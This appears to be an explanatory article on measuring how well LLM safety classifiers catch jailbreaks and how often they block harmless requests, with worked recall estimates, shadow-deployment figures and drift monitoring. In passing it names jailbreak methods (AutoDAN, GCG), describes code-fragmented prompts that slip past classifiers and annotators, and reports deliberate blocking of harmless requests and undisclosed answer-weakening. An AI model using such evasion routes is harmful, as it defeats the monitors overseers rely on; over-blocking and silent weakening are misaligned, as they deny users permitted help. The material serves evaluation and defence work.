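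The method did much worse on new kinds of attacks. The researchers tested the retrained detector on jailbreaks from two automated methods, AutoDAN and GCG, neither of which appears in the dataset. It caught 10% of the AutoDAN jailbreaks that produced harmful answers and 14% of the GCG ones. Retraining the detector on its own labels would probably not have fixed this, because it would have added most of these attacks to the training data as harmless prompts.

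A second detector, which judges a prompt by its effect rather than its wording, caught 51% and 79%. When a prompt gets a harmful answer, the detector separates the suspected jailbreak from the request, attaches the jailbreak to ten other harmful requests, and checks how many kinds of harm appear in the answers. On the main dataset, it caught 95.9% of successful jailbreaks with a 1% false-positive rate. It is a useful source of examples for people to label, but it can't find attacks whose harmful answers the toxicity filter misses.

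### Estimating recall when harm is rare

Because Tonneau and colleagues labelled every tweet in their samples, they could count the hateful ones that a classifier missed. But 20,000 tweets at a prevalence of 0.7% contain only about 140 hateful ones, and the Kenyan sample contained 31. With 140, a recall near 50% has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points.

Sampling flagged and unflagged messages separately reduces the amount of labelling needed. For example, if a classifier flags 10,000 of 1,000,000 messages, a team can label a random sample from each group.

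| Group | Messages | Labelled | Harmful found | Estimated harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 10,000 | 500 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Unflagged | 990,000 | 2,000 | 1 | 495 |

Estimated recall is 1,000 / (1,000 + 495) = 67%. However, the 495 is extrapolated from one harmful message found in 2,000. That result is compatible with about 12 to 2,750 harmful messages among the unflagged, so recall could be anywhere from about 27% to 99%. The 1,000 is also uncertain, with a range of about 750 to 1,300, but this affects the recall estimate much less.

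The estimate is also biased, as *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012) explains for estimates of this kind. If there are 495 missed messages, 37% of samples of 2,000 will contain none of them and give an estimated recall of 100%. Samples with two missed messages give an estimate of 50%. The average estimate over all possible samples is about 74%, although the true recall is 67%.

Labeling another 1,000 random messages would turn up only 0.5 more harmful ones on average. The team can find more with stratified sampling, by labeling more messages from the groups where missed harm is most likely, such as those that scored just below the threshold. The team then has to weight each group's results by the group's size, as with texts near to and far from the training data.

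Suppose the team takes the 40,000 highest-scoring unflagged messages, labels a random sample of 1,000 and finds 12 harmful. About 1,920 of its original 2,000 labels belong to the other 950,000 unflagged messages. Suppose also that the one harmful message in the original sample was among the 40,000 high scorers, so none of these 1,920 messages is harmful.

| Group | Messages | Labelled | Harmful found | Estimated harmful |
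|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 10,000 | 500 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Unflagged, high score | 40,000 | 1,000 | 12 | 480 |
| Unflagged, low score | 950,000 | 1,920 | 0 | 0 |

Estimated recall is now 68%. Finding 12 harmful messages in 1,000 is consistent with about 250 to 840 in the whole high-scoring group. If the low-scoring group contains almost no harmful messages, recall is between about 54% and 80%, a much narrower range than 27% to 99%.

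*Classifier Risk Estimation under Limited Labeling Resources* (2016) gives a variance formula that shows where the gain comes from. Applied to counts, it is

variance = the sum, over all groups, of N² × p(1 − p) / n

Here N is the number of messages in a group, p is the share that are harmful and n is the number labelled. The standard error (the square root of the variance) is about 495 messages for the simple sample of unflagged messages. Splitting the unflagged messages into two groups reduces it to about 160 if the low-scoring group contains 15 harmful messages.

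When a sample of n messages contains no harmful ones, the true share could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. That means the low-scoring group could contain nearly 1,500 harmful messages, which would reduce recall to about 34%. To lower that maximum to 100, the team would have to label about 28,500 low-scoring messages without finding any harmful ones. The narrower range therefore depends on the classifier giving most missed attacks a fairly high score, but some attacks get very low ones. On Llama-3, for example, HiddenDetect scored most SAA jailbreaks below most harmless prompts.

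The groups don't have to come from the classifier under test. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) notes that a poor choice of groups makes the estimate of prevalence less precise but doesn't bias it, because people still decide the labels. A team could therefore use a second detector, user reports or similarity to known attacks to choose which unflagged messages to sample more heavily. *On the Importance of Adaptive Data Collection for Extremely Imbalanced Pairwise Tasks* (2020) uses similarity to find rare errors in a different task, then weights the results to correct for the uneven sampling. With any of these methods, every message needs some chance of selection, and the team has to record that chance.

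### Counting false alarms before enforcement

False alarms are easier to measure, since nearly all traffic is harmless. In a shadow deployment, a company can run a new classifier on live messages and record what it would have blocked, without blocking anything. The flag rate includes real attacks as well as false alarms, so the share of all messages that are false alarms can't be higher than the flag rate.

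*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes classifiers that Anthropic built to block requests about dangerous weapons. An early prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, the company's chatbot service. The researchers then expanded the list of permitted topics in the training data and reset the thresholds, among other changes. In a random sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, an improved version for chemical weapons raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. That is only about 19 extra refusals, so given sampling error, the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points. The increase was larger for questions about chemistry, which can't be seen in an average over all conversations.

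Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran a later system in shadow deployment for a month from 1 December 2025, and it flagged 0.05% of queries. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, they compare this with the earlier 0.38%, but that figure is an increase in refused conversations, not a share of queries. Their own version of the earlier design flagged only 0.073% of production queries, so most of the apparent improvement can't come from the new design.

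The flag rate depends heavily on whether it is measured per query or per conversation. If a classifier flags 0.05% of queries independently, it will interrupt about 1% of 20-query conversations. A user who asks about chemistry all day could have a much higher rate.

These results also show how thresholds set on one dataset perform on another. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds for two of their systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations, and on production traffic the systems refused 0.073% and 0.038%. Tehabsim and colleagues had found far too many false alarms when they moved thresholds from curated prompts to real ones. Here the thresholds came from real conversations, and the systems refused less traffic than planned. A threshold set too high may also miss attacks that a lower one would have caught.

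Anthropic's published figures for its 2026 models are less precise. At the launch of Claude Fable 5 in June, Anthropic said the model's safeguards would trigger in under 5% of sessions on average, and that some of the blocked requests would be harmless. Fortune (2026) reported the company's estimate that a separate set of restrictions, which weakened the model's answers without telling users, would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Neither figure is a false-positive rate, because both combine harmless and harmful requests.

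It isn't always clear what should count as a false positive. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately blocks some probably harmless requests as a safety margin. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 defines false positives as uses "the classifier is not intended to block". Under that definition, a harmless request inside the margin might not count as a false positive, although the person who sent it would probably consider it one.

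Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) reported that an update had cut biology-related blocks by about 85% in testing. Fable 5 had launched with almost all biology queries blocked, and the company rewrote the classifier's rules to allow more of them, so much of the reduction could come from a narrower rule rather than better detection. Anthropic says the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful content, but doesn't report what share of it the classifier misses.

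OpenAI tests GPT-5.6 on a set of cases called Production Benchmarks. The name can mislead, because OpenAI built the set from cases that earlier models had handled badly. The GPT-5.6 system card warns that the error rates don't represent average traffic. The rates also measure the model alone, without the classifiers that guard it.

### Privacy and labelling errors

Outside researchers can rarely sample private conversations. Piet and colleagues say that user traffic would give the most accurate test but that privacy restrictions rule it out, so they simulated their attacks. Tweets are public, so Tonneau and colleagues could publish theirs with usernames removed. But their annotators saw replies without the conversation around them, and some replies may have been hateful only in context.

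Labelling is expensive. HateDay required 720,000 individual labels, and its annotators had to read hateful material. Using fewer annotators would save money but would be risky, because small error rates have large effects when harm is rare. Suppose annotators wrongly mark one harmless message in 1,000 as harmful. Among 990,000 unflagged messages, that would add about 990 false attacks to the 495 real ones and lower the estimated recall from 67% to 40%. HateDay's three annotators disagreed on 6.6% of tweets, while only 0.7% of tweets were hateful. A second review of every harmful label in the unflagged sample would take little work, since there are so few.

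Annotators can also miss attacks. Cunningham and colleagues describe prompts that scatter a harmful question across the functions of a computer program and ask the model to reassemble it. An annotator who sees only an ordinary-looking program may label it harmless, just as the classifier did. The estimate of missed harm then omits the attack, so recall looks higher than it is. Showing annotators the model's answer as well as the prompt would help, although the answer may be in code too.

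### Traffic that changes after the sample

A sample describes only the period it came from, so a team can monitor unlabelled traffic for signs of change between samples. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) tested such monitors on four classifiers. The monitors detected 91.5% of the shifts and raised false alarms in 5.6% of matched streams without a shift.

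Slow changes are harder to catch early. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) added attacks from a new family of harm to a stream of harmless messages, raising their share steadily from zero to 30% over 19,000 messages. The monitor raised an alarm in all 100 runs, but the attacks had reached a median share of 11.5% by then. At that share, about 420 attacks would already have arrived. The monitor also raised false alarms in 14 of 90 streams without attacks.

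An attack share of 11.5% is about 16 times the average prevalence of hate speech in HateDay. A new jailbreak that makes up 0.1% of traffic might never set off a monitor like this one, even though that would be 1,000 attacks in every million messages. To find it, a team would still need to label new samples regularly, including some of the messages that its classifier scores as safest.
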